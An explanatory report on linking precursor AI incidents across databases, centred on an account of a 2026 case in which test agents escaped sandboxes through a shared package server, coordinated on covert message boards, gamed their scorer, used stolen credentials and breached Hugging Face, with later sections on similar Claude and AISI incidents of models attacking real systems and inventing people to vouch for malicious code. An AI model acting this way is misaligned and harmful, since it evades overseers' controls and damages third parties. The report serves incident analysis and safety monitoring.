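# Linking related precursor incidents across separate AI failure reports

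## What precursor incidents are and where reports of AI failures are kept

In safety engineering, a precursor is an earlier, less serious event that either shares a cause with a later serious harm or is a step in the chain leading to it. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries collect precursors to learn from them, because small failures happen far more often than disasters and do less harm. People who study failures of artificial intelligence (AI) would like to do the same, but the records they need are kept in different places. One faulty AI product may appear in its developer's security log, a complaint in a customer's files, a confidential filing with a regulator and a news story in a public database, and usually nobody compares the four. Linking precursor incidents means working out which of these records describe the same event, and which describe different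 events that share a cause or where one led to the other.

The standard examples of precursor incidents come from spaceflight. The failure of an O-ring, a rubber seal in a booster rocket, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, after O-rings had partially failed several times before. NASA's managers had seen debris hit the shuttle on many flights before a piece of insulating foam pierced Columbia's heat shield in 2003. Both sets of warnings look obvious now, but organisations find it hard to recognise such events at the time, as *Flirting with Disaster*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out.

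The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), which came out of a workshop for the aerospace, aviation, chemical, health-care and nuclear industries, broadly defines precursors as the conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents. Its appendix, *A Note on Definitions*, narrows this to events in the accident chain and distinguishes precursors from near misses, which it describes as almost complete progressions towards an accident, with one event lacking. For example, a worker leaving a gas valve open is a precursor. If gas then fills the room and only the lack of a spark prevents an explosion, the whole episode is a near miss, and a particularly severe kind of precursor. In either case, an analyst has only a candidate precursor until the later harm happens.

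### Reports, incidents and hazards

A report is one document about an event, such as a news article, a company's disclosure or a form filed with a regulator. An incident is the event itself, and one incident may have dozens of reports. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that the researcher Sean McGregor began work on in 2018, depends on this distinction. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), by Atherton and McGregor, illustrates it with a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. If a regulator later investigates the obstruction, the regulator's notice is another report on the same incident, and the editors add it to the existing entry.

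There is less agreement on what counts as an incident. AIID's editors accept "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part. The *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident more narrowly, as one that directly or indirectly leads to actual harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event or condition that could plausibly lead to such harm, but has not, is a hazard.

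In one example from the AIID guide, a fraudster clones a voice, and the victim is about to transfer money when a bank employee steps in. AIID's editors would record this as an incident because someone outside the system prevented an imminent loss. Under the OECD's wording, the same event is a hazard if it did no other harm. A researcher who searched both collections for "incidents" would therefore find it only in AIID's.

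The guide also limits near harms to events where something independent of the AI system prevented the outcome. An event qualifies if a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't qualify, because the safeguard worked. This rule is reasonable for a database of harms, but an engineer looking for precursors would want to know how often the safeguard had to act.

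AIID records risks without an event in a separate category, the "issue". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) takes the idea from computer security, where specialists catalogue a known software weakness separately from any attack that exploits it. The paper's example is a set of at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. AIID's editors had no category for these reports because they described a serious potential for harm but no confirmed misidentification.

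Other definitions differ on whether harm must have occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several and finds that policy-oriented ones, including the EU AI Act's "serious incident", mostly require realised harm, while broader ones also include events that could have caused it. AIAAIC, an independent public repository of AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies, uses a broader definition, though one limited to events that become public. ISO/IEC 25870, from the international standards bodies, also defines incidents broadly, as something that "results or can result in harm", including near misses, according to slides from NIST, the US standards agency. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts near misses, and notes that no consensus definition had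 emerged as of July 2025.

Even with an agreed definition, many events would be hard to classify. In an early classification of 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database, annotators marked 41 as having caused harm and 15 as near misses, but could not tell which the other 44 were.

Other industries have long faced the problem of where to set the threshold for reporting. According to a National Academy of Engineering report, a high threshold misses significant events, especially unanticipated ones, while a low one overwhelms analysts with false alarms and can convince staff that the system is worthless. A precise definition of a reportable precursor may be impossible for new or immature technologies, according to the same report, and AI is surely one of them.

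### Who keeps the records

A silo is a store of reports that nobody routinely compares with reports held elsewhere. Reports of AI failures are kept in several kinds of silo, and each kind has different gaps.

The public databases draw mainly on news. AIID's editors work from published sources, many of them submitted by the public, and AIAAIC's curators also gather cases by hand. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is largely automatic. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models pick out and group the ones about AI incidents and hazards. A newer type of collection draws on social media. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched users' posts for cases of AI systems acting deceptively or against instructions, and its compilers had to handle many posts about the same incident.

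An AI failure must pass six filters to enter such a collection, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and record it. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's scope. Losses compound across the filters, so if half of the cases passed each one, to take an invented figure, one in 64 would be included. The real odds vary widely, from good for a shocking chatbot reply that spreads online in English to very low for a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country.

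This process misses many precursors, because they are mild by definition and journalists seldom write about failures that had no serious consequences. Atherton and McGregor say that harms inside private organisations may be under-represented, and that a lack of records is not evidence that a sector has no incidents.

The companies that build and run AI systems hold much of the missing material. According to Sidhu and colleagues, providers screen inputs and outputs with fast filters, re-examine flagged items with slower classifiers, and periodically review pooled logs for patterns that both missed. These logs are the richest source of near misses, but they are also incomplete. In a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, which Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

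Companies also have a legal reason not to disclose failures. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that a candid written account of a harm is what a plaintiff's lawyer would hope to obtain, so the firms that understand their failures best are the most reluctant to document them. Many instead collect what he calls "incident analogues": user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws. This makes records harder to connect, since the earlier event may be filed as a software bug and never described as an incident.

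Regulators hold a third set of records, mostly confidential. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require reports of certain serious events, but the thresholds are too high to include most precursors. Reports under the EU AI Act go to national authorities or to the EU's AI Office, depending on the type of system, and Mengesha and colleagues note that no one has a mandate to consolidate or publish them. The California and New York laws do not require public disclosure either. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes these formal notifications from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments.

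Some sectors have their own reporting systems. In American health care, the non-profit ECRI has run a Problem Reporting Network for medical devices and technology since 1972. On 25 August 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the network would now explicitly take reports of AI errors and near misses. Clinicians and hospitals can report a suspected error free and in confidence, whether it reached a patient or staff caught it first. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts triage and investigate each submission and tell the submitter what they found. When they identify a safety risk, ECRI sends a hazard report to manufacturers, care providers and regulators.

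This is close to what a precursor programme needs, because a single body sees cases from many hospitals and has the expertise to investigate causes. But it covers only health care and depends on staff noticing the error. In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. ECRI says health care has no central mechanism for tracking how often AI tools go wrong. Reports alone are not enough to calculate that rate, which also requires the number of uses or opportunities for failure.

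The founders of AIID hoped that incident databases would be more connected. In their 2022 paper, McGregor and colleagues designed an incident number that begins with the name of the authority that issued it, so that national and private databases could refer to one another's entries without confusion. In June 2026, McGregor wrote that the federated system had not materialised as hoped.

Sidhu and colleagues similarly concluded in July 2026 that mature high-risk industries build near-miss monitoring into their detection systems, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The signs of one incident may also be spread across a model's developer, a cloud provider, partner companies and the firms whose applications use the model's output, so that no single organisation sees them all. ECRI's expansion a month later partly fills the monitoring gap in healthcare, but it does little to bring together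 signs spread across organisations, because a hospital's report contains only what the hospital could see.

### Same event, shared cause, causal chain

An invented case shows what someone could find by obtaining records from several silos. Suppose a vendor sells a customer-service agent, an AI system that can look up and edit customer accounts as well as answer questions, and four records exist across the silos.

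- **The vendor's log, 3 March.** During a trial on live data the agent began to delete accounts that it had wrongly marked as duplicates. An engineer who happened to be watching cancelled the job, and no data was lost.
- **A hotel's support ticket, 12 April.** The agent deleted 40 guest profiles. Staff restored them from a backup the same day and asked the vendor for a quicker way to do so, without describing what had gone wrong. The vendor responded by giving the agent access to backups, for every customer.
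- **A retailer's internal report, 20 May.** The agent deleted 60,000 customer accounts and then overwrote the backup with the damaged file.
- **A news database entry, 24 May.** A chain store lost "about 50,000" loyalty accounts after an error by an AI assistant. The entry does not name the vendor.

On all three occasions the agent wrongly treated accounts with no recent activity as duplicates. The four records form six pairs.

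| Pair of records | Link |
|---|---|
| Retailer's report and news entry | Same event |
| Vendor's log and hotel's ticket | Shared cause |
| Vendor's log and retailer's report | Shared cause |
| Vendor's log and news entry | Shared cause |
| Hotel's ticket and retailer's report | Shared cause and causal chain |
| Hotel's ticket and news entry | Shared cause and causal chain |

A same-event link is a judgement that two records describe one event. The retailer's report and the news entry differ in date and in the number of accounts, but both concern the loss of 20 May. Linking them removes a duplicate, reducing four records to three events. It also combines their details, so a reader of the news entry can learn which vendor's agent was involved. The link does not show what happened before 20 May.

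A shared-cause link is a judgement that two different events arose from the same fault, behaviour or condition. The March trial did not cause the retailer's loss, just as a damaged O-ring on an earlier flight did not cause the loss of Challenger. But an engineer who traced the March deletions to the way inactive accounts were treated, and fixed that, would have prevented both later events.

A causal-chain link is a judgement that one event helped cause another. Without the deletion at the hotel, nobody would have requested quicker recovery, the agent would not have had access to backups, and the retailer could have restored its accounts within the day. This link points to a different repair, revoking the agent's access to backups. An analyst who found only the shared fault could correct it and leave the agent able to overwrite backups the next time something else went wrong.

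So only the shared-cause and causal-chain links can reveal a precursor. Same-event matching still has to come first, partly because duplicates are common. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) searched 17 kinds of source for failures and weaknesses of AI agents and gathered 602 candidates, of which 115 were duplicates. One of the remaining 487 records resembles the invented case. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

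Matching can go wrong in two ways. A missed link leaves records of the same event separate, so the retailer's loss looks like two losses. A false merge combines records of different events. For example, someone could mistake the hotel's ticket for an early account of the retailer's loss, since both describe the same agent deleting customer data. Merging them would remove the April event from the record, along with the warning it provided. A false merge is the worse mistake for anyone searching for precursors, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that pools three public databases, instructs the language model that sorts the records to keep them separate when in doubt.

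Existing databases only partly support links between different events. AIID uses the term "variant" for a distinct incident that involves the same AI system as one already recorded and has substantially similar causes and harms. This links incidents by shared cause, but the requirement of similar harms is hard for precursors to meet, because by definition they did less damage than what followed. AIID's editors can also mark two entries as related when they have an actor, a mechanism or a lawsuit in common, but Atherton and McGregor caution that such a link does not prove a common cause.

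Public databases rarely hold the evidence needed for that kind of proof. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, trace an agent's failure from its training and design, through the tools and information it had, to a mistake in how it understood or carried out the task. To test which of these mattered, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and details of its tools. The agent's written reasoning can also help, but voluntary public databases usually lack it because it may be sensitive. Kumar and colleagues found that none of AIID, AIM and AIAAIC requires its compilers to record how an agent's failure came about, though AIID has optional fields for causes. In the invented case, a reader of the news entry could not tell that the agent had mistaken inactive accounts for duplicates. The vendor's log would show this, but the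 vendor has no duty to publish it.

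## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach and the signals that came before it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Companies seldom publish the internal records that could link such an event to earlier ones, but on 26 August OpenAI released a technical report that goes back to the spring. According to the report, staff had noticed related behaviour at least three times before the breach.

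The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep a model's actions away from the internet and from other agents. Many tasks need ordinary software packages, so OpenAI let the sandboxes use an internal copy of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. The server could go online to fetch packages, and most of the problems between May and July occurred through it.

### What OpenAI's staff saw and when

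The first signs came from training runs. On 8 May OpenAI accidentally gave an agent the impossible task of completing a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive without internet access. The agent tried to get online through an Artifactory server and failed, but left a file on the server. Four days later another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note there asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, and the server became a message board for agents that should have been working alone.

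By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom the team told.

On 11 June, OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model that could read what earlier models had left on the server, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. This is very probably the unreleased research model that later carried out most of the breach.

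On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. The responders correctly traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

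The agents continued for another week, until late on 4 July their traffic overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes that together amounted to an administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. Rebuilding the server also removed the message board, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, describes as a side effect. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

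When deciding whether to restart, the leaders responsible for the July response had not realised that the board existed or that communication between agents mattered. Yet a team at the same company had seen the board in May, and the responders of 27 June had described it correctly. Information can therefore fail to reach the people who need it even within one company.

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents regained internet access through Artifactory. They had a new message board later that day. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board. From 11 to 13 July, agents used exposed credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's own software to run code on 41 production servers, take full control of at least one machine and download four private code repositories.

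OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research examine how the agents behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched had used the main July board. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to generate the answers to their tests. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed that it would reject an answer obtained by cheating.

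The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and expected some errors to remain. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but the investigators said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

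The agreed scope of Wijk and colleagues' work excluded the events in training, OpenAI's response and whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern of similar incidents, which is where a search for precursors would begin. They do report that several researchers told them the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. Their work is good evidence of how the agents behaved in July, but apart from that report it contains almost nothing about who knew what beforehand. OpenAI's own account remains the main source on that question.

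### How the two investigations came together

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous agent system that carried out many thousands of actions from many short-lived sandboxes and appeared to be built on a tool for security research. The company did not know which model the attacker had used, but thought it might be either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one. It had already reported the incident to law enforcement.

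Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from logs on an outside sandbox that the agents had used, and matched them to logs from its own platform, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). This showed what the agents had done, but the disclosure of 16 July did not identify the attacker.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had been running large numbers of agents in sandboxes on a security test, and with hindsight the public description of the intrusion fits that test closely. But the description would also have fitted a criminal group with a capable model, and OpenAI's staff did not connect the intrusion to their test.

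On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. The activity was part of a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that attack had not contributed to the Hugging Face breach. By then the FBI knew of the breach, according to people interviewed by Reuters and cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

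OpenAI's investigators followed the traces to an account on an outside storage service, which the company calls only Organization 1. Agents had been keeping files there, including Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two that it knew its attacker had taken. It then reported that its evidence contained the hostname, or network address, of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day, about a week after the attack ended.

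These details settled in a day what a good written description had left open, because a shared feature is stronger evidence that two records concern the same event when unrelated records rarely share it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one in every 1,000 pairs of records concerns the same event. In one pair, both records mention autonomous agents using stolen credentials, which is true of 80% of matching pairs and 10% of unrelated ones. That multiplies the odds of a match by eight, but the pair is still more than 99% likely to concern two different events. If both records instead contain the same secret credential, which happens in half of matching pairs and one in a million unrelated ones, the odds rise by a factor of 500,000, and the pair is more than 99% likely to concern the same event.

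A missing identifier proves much less, because half of the genuine pairs in the same example have no credential in common. An analyst who required a shared credential would miss those pairs.

The three identifiers in the real case varied in strength. Agents had found some Hugging Face credentials and the login for the Organization 1 account in publicly accessible places, so two unrelated attackers could in principle have used the same ones. OpenAI treated the shared credentials as making a common incident possible, and the other two matches as further support. The hostname is harder to explain as a coincidence because it belonged to a server inside OpenAI. Unlike the stolen credentials alone, it also showed where the attack had come from.

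An investigator also has to know what an identifier refers to. Wijk and colleagues repeatedly saw the label "PHASEONE" on the July message board and took it for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. They didn't learn until their third visit that it was an agent's name.

Public reports rarely contain such identifiers. Hugging Face's disclosure understandably included none of the three, so an outsider comparing published documents could have relied only on the description. The AI Incident Database now groups 12 reports of the breach, including statements by both companies, under *Incident 1604*. Its editors could do this because OpenAI had announced the connection. Their dated notes begin in early July and do not mention the signals of May and June.

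### Which earlier events count as precursors

The 20 July match linked reports of the same event, so it did not show whether the earlier trouble at OpenAI contributed to the breach. Each earlier event has to be judged separately.

| Earlier event | Who at OpenAI is known to have noticed by 7 July | Link to the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in training start a message board, 12–13 May | An internal team, in late May | Shared behaviour; possible causal chain through training |
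| Agents use exposed Hugging Face credentials, 13 May | Nobody | Shared behaviour |
| Agents reach the internet through Artifactory, 26 May | The same internal team | Shared behaviour and server; possible causal chain through training |
| Agents use exposed credentials to set up software on Hugging Face, 26 May | Nobody | Shared behaviour; no evidence of a causal chain |
| Agents take control of Artifactory, 26 June–4 July | Responders on 27 June and 5 July | Shared behaviour and server; different flaw |

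The last row shows that whether two incidents share a cause depends on how an analyst describes it. In July the agents escaped through a different flaw from the one OpenAI had just repaired, so the June compromise and the July breach have different causes if the cause is defined as the faulty code. But in both cases, agents that OpenAI wanted to isolate could reach a shared server with its own internet connection, and they attacked that server when they got stuck. Described this way, the cause is the same and needs a different repair. Patching the first flaw left the server in place for agents to attack again, and OpenAI closed that route after 20 July by removing the server from the research environment.

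Agents also faced impossible tasks in both the May and July incidents. The agents of 8 and 12 May looked for a way out because they could not finish their work with what OpenAI had given them. ExploitGym had the same problem on a larger scale, since OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July board. The gap is too large to be a coincidence, but it is a correlation within one incident, and OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them work.

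On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials on Hugging Face, six weeks before the company's agents broke into the platform. The agents in May belonged to an unrelated research project and went online through a service that OpenAI had provided for the purpose. OpenAI has no evidence that their activity was connected to the breach, and the shared victim is not enough to make it a step towards the breach. The two incidents do share a behaviour, since in both, agents used other people's credentials to get something they needed for a task.

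OpenAI's account of May may also be incomplete. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found evidence that from 13 May the company's agents had used two hijacked Hugging Face accounts to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reported that this looked like an attempt to test the network, and that there was no evidence of an actual breach. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, and it told Hugging Face privately about his findings. Outside experts attributed the activity to OpenAI's agents because it resembled their known behaviour, which is weaker evidence than the identifiers of 20 July.

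According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, agents from OpenAI had also used a German wiki as a message board earlier in 2026, in events that closely paralleled those leading to the breach. The two incidents can be classed as the same kind of failure without a shared flaw or server. Such similarities are more useful for finding recurring behavior than for identifying who or what was responsible.

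The argument that the earlier incidents helped cause the breach is based on how the model was trained. OpenAI trained the research model behind the breach during the period when agents had unintended access to the board and the internet. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward, and some agents earned rewards by breaking the limits set for them. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software exploited a weakness in the test, copied the original and received a high score. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that agents probed their surroundings more often as the run went on. The overall rate of forbidden communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

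If this is right, the events of May and June helped make the model more likely to do the same in July. The rebuild had wiped the messages but could not remove what the model had learned. This remains an inference, because OpenAI has published no comparison with a similar model trained without the board and says in its summary only that the reinforcement may have contributed.

The breach has a firmer causal link to what came after it. On 19 July, agents using a different unreleased model found security keys in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. The keys were there only because earlier agents had left them.

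### Whether linking the signals would have prevented the breach

In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its summary, published the same day, replaces "could" with "should". Two press headlines turned the admission into a claim about prevention: The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* and Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. But an earlier response might have failed, as the response of 5 July did.

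Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs. Linking records can help with signs that people miss, but it does much less about signs they have seen and decided to tolerate, and OpenAI had both problems.

The internal team's observation in late May left the most time to change course. If it had reached someone able to cut the server's internet connection, the research model might have trained without that connection from 11 June. But someone would first have had to see an agent passing notes as a security problem. OpenAI knew of no harm to anyone at that point, and agents often cheat in training, which OpenAI says is a problem in all current frontier language models. The May observation stands out now partly because we know what followed.

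Wiedermann-Moeller believes catching the agents' activity on Hugging Face that month could have prevented the July attack. He may be right, but nobody at OpenAI is known to have noticed the activity then, so linking it to other incidents would have required better detection first.

More linking would have changed little on 27 June. The responders had already connected the alert to the ExploitGym run, the message board and the agents' movement through the network. They knew most of what mattered and let the run continue. A record of the May observation might have made them more cautious, but the evidence they had was already serious.

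The case for linking incidents is strongest for the period between 5 and 7 July. Leaders who had seen the earlier observations could have recognised that agents had been getting round their restrictions for six weeks, by more than one route, and that closing another would probably not stop them. They would then have had a good reason to delay the restart or remove the server. The evaluations that led to the breach began after the restart, so even a short delay would have postponed it. Whether a delay would have prevented a breach altogether is less clear, because OpenAI would still have had a model with the same tendencies and a test full of impossible tasks. Even without the earlier observations, the leaders had enough reason to pause for longer than two days, because they knew that agents had taken administrator control of a shared server.

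Nobody outside OpenAI could have made the connection, because the company did not speak publicly about the message board until 5 August. The Next Web notes that EU reporting duties may not cover a research model that was never on the market.

Press reports of ignored warnings make the failure to act look more like a pattern. Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times investigation that DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes such concerns seriously.

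The Times had seen the messages, so the warnings are well supported, although the employees who described what happened next did so anonymously. The warnings were about monitoring in general and did not identify the message board or any other precursor, so nobody could have learned from them that agents were about to attack Hugging Face. They do suggest that a fuller file of linked incidents would have gone to managers who were under pressure to keep testing and had already turned down a more general version of the same argument.

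### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first dealt with the immediate danger. It blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. Its longer-term changes to incident response address both the failure to pass signals on and the failure to act on them.

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what its developers intended, to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The procedure will define which behaviours staff must escalate, and at what level of severity. These include attempts to get round security boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, so an observation like the one in late May should now go to people with the authority to respond. The procedure will also specify which teams must take part, who can stop or isolate a run, and who can approve a restart. OpenAI says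 that novel behaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of a safety or a security incident. This may partly explain why the May observation led to no action, though the company does not say so.

OpenAI now runs automatic monitors over the written reasoning of its most capable models during training and testing, wherever the models can use tools. The monitors page staff when they detect dangerous behaviour. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is the change most directly relevant to 27 June, when the evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also building tools to shut down whole classes of evaluation at once, and wants runs to end automatically if nobody answers a page.

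According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI tested the system on an incident it had already studied in detail. The warning would have helped only if the responders had used it to stop the run, so the 30-minute rule is at least as important as the monitors.

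The published plan does not include a register for staff to compare each new alert with earlier ones, or a standing arrangement for exchanging identifiers with other companies. Handling safety, security and alignment incidents in one process should make alerts easier to compare, but exchanging identifiers would still depend on someone making a call like the one on 20 July.

In September OpenAI revealed that the new safeguards had failed to stop its latest model from reaching the internet, DT Next reported, and that a review of past activity had found other unauthorised access that nobody had detected at the time. This time the company paused training of its most advanced models, and later decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns that its own researchers had raised.

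## How one disclosure led other AI developers and testers to find similar incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability, run without the usual safeguards in an environment meant to have almost no internet access. This description was detailed enough for other developers that ran similar tests to recognise the set-up and check whether the same thing had happened to them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began checking two days after the announcement. By mid-October, AI developers and testers had published more than 20 further incidents, some of them older than the breach.

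### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic looked for cases where Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Its reviewers searched transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did, from 141,006 test runs where this might have been possible. They began on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

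All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

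Irregular, an outside security-testing company, had built the exercises. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website during one of Irregular's tests, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August. ComplexDiscovery reported that Meta had also disclosed an incident, which an Irregular spokesperson traced to the same problem. OpenAI therefore learned of its case from a supplier that worked for several developers, rather than from its own logs.

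In general, the method begins when one organisation publishes a description of a failure. Others turn it into a query, such as "runs in which a model reached the internet from a sealed environment", and search their own logs. An organisation that finds a match may publish a summary, which can give others something new to search for. In its post of 30 July, Anthropic described a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, a detail that had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic also encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews. The logs mostly stay private. Anthropic released a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident but initially withheld the others to protect the affected organisations.

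The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its incident differently, through security monitoring that on 28 July flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff contained the problem within about an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August. Since 25 July, agents in 10 of 122 runs had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source program and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer rejected the change. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

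AISI's evaluation began the day after Anthropic identified its three incidents. The evaluation included Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package, and AISI had deliberately switched on internet access. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. A private warning on 24 July to everyone testing the model might have persuaded AISI to restrict that access or to watch the runs as they happened. But Anthropic would have had to send it after one day's work, before it understood what it had found.

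### What a log search needs and what it misses

Anthropic's July search missed a fourth incident. The reviewers had left out some transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and staff found them in August while assembling files for METR, the evaluation organisation that had also examined OpenAI's agents. They discovered that in January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system. The model had accidentally made its assigned target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a flaw in the set-up prevented it from stopping, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anthropic could reconstruct the incident about seven months later only because it had kept the transcripts.

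Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The company reported on 9 September that this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Few developers could run a search on that scale. The Next Web points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it, so an expensive search also delays that duty.

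Incidents like these are hard to find because they are rare and resemble the authorized testing around them. The first three Claude incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate at below one in 10,000 advanced simulations and says the incidents usually began hundreds of turns into a run. Logs of hacking tests are full of attacks that the model was supposed to carry out, and ordinary security tools flag those too. If a filter wrongly flagged a hypothetical 1% of innocent runs, Anthropic's reviewers would have had to check about 1,400 false alarms alongside the six real cases. A useful disclosure therefore has to include what set the incident apart, such as connections to addresses outside the test network.

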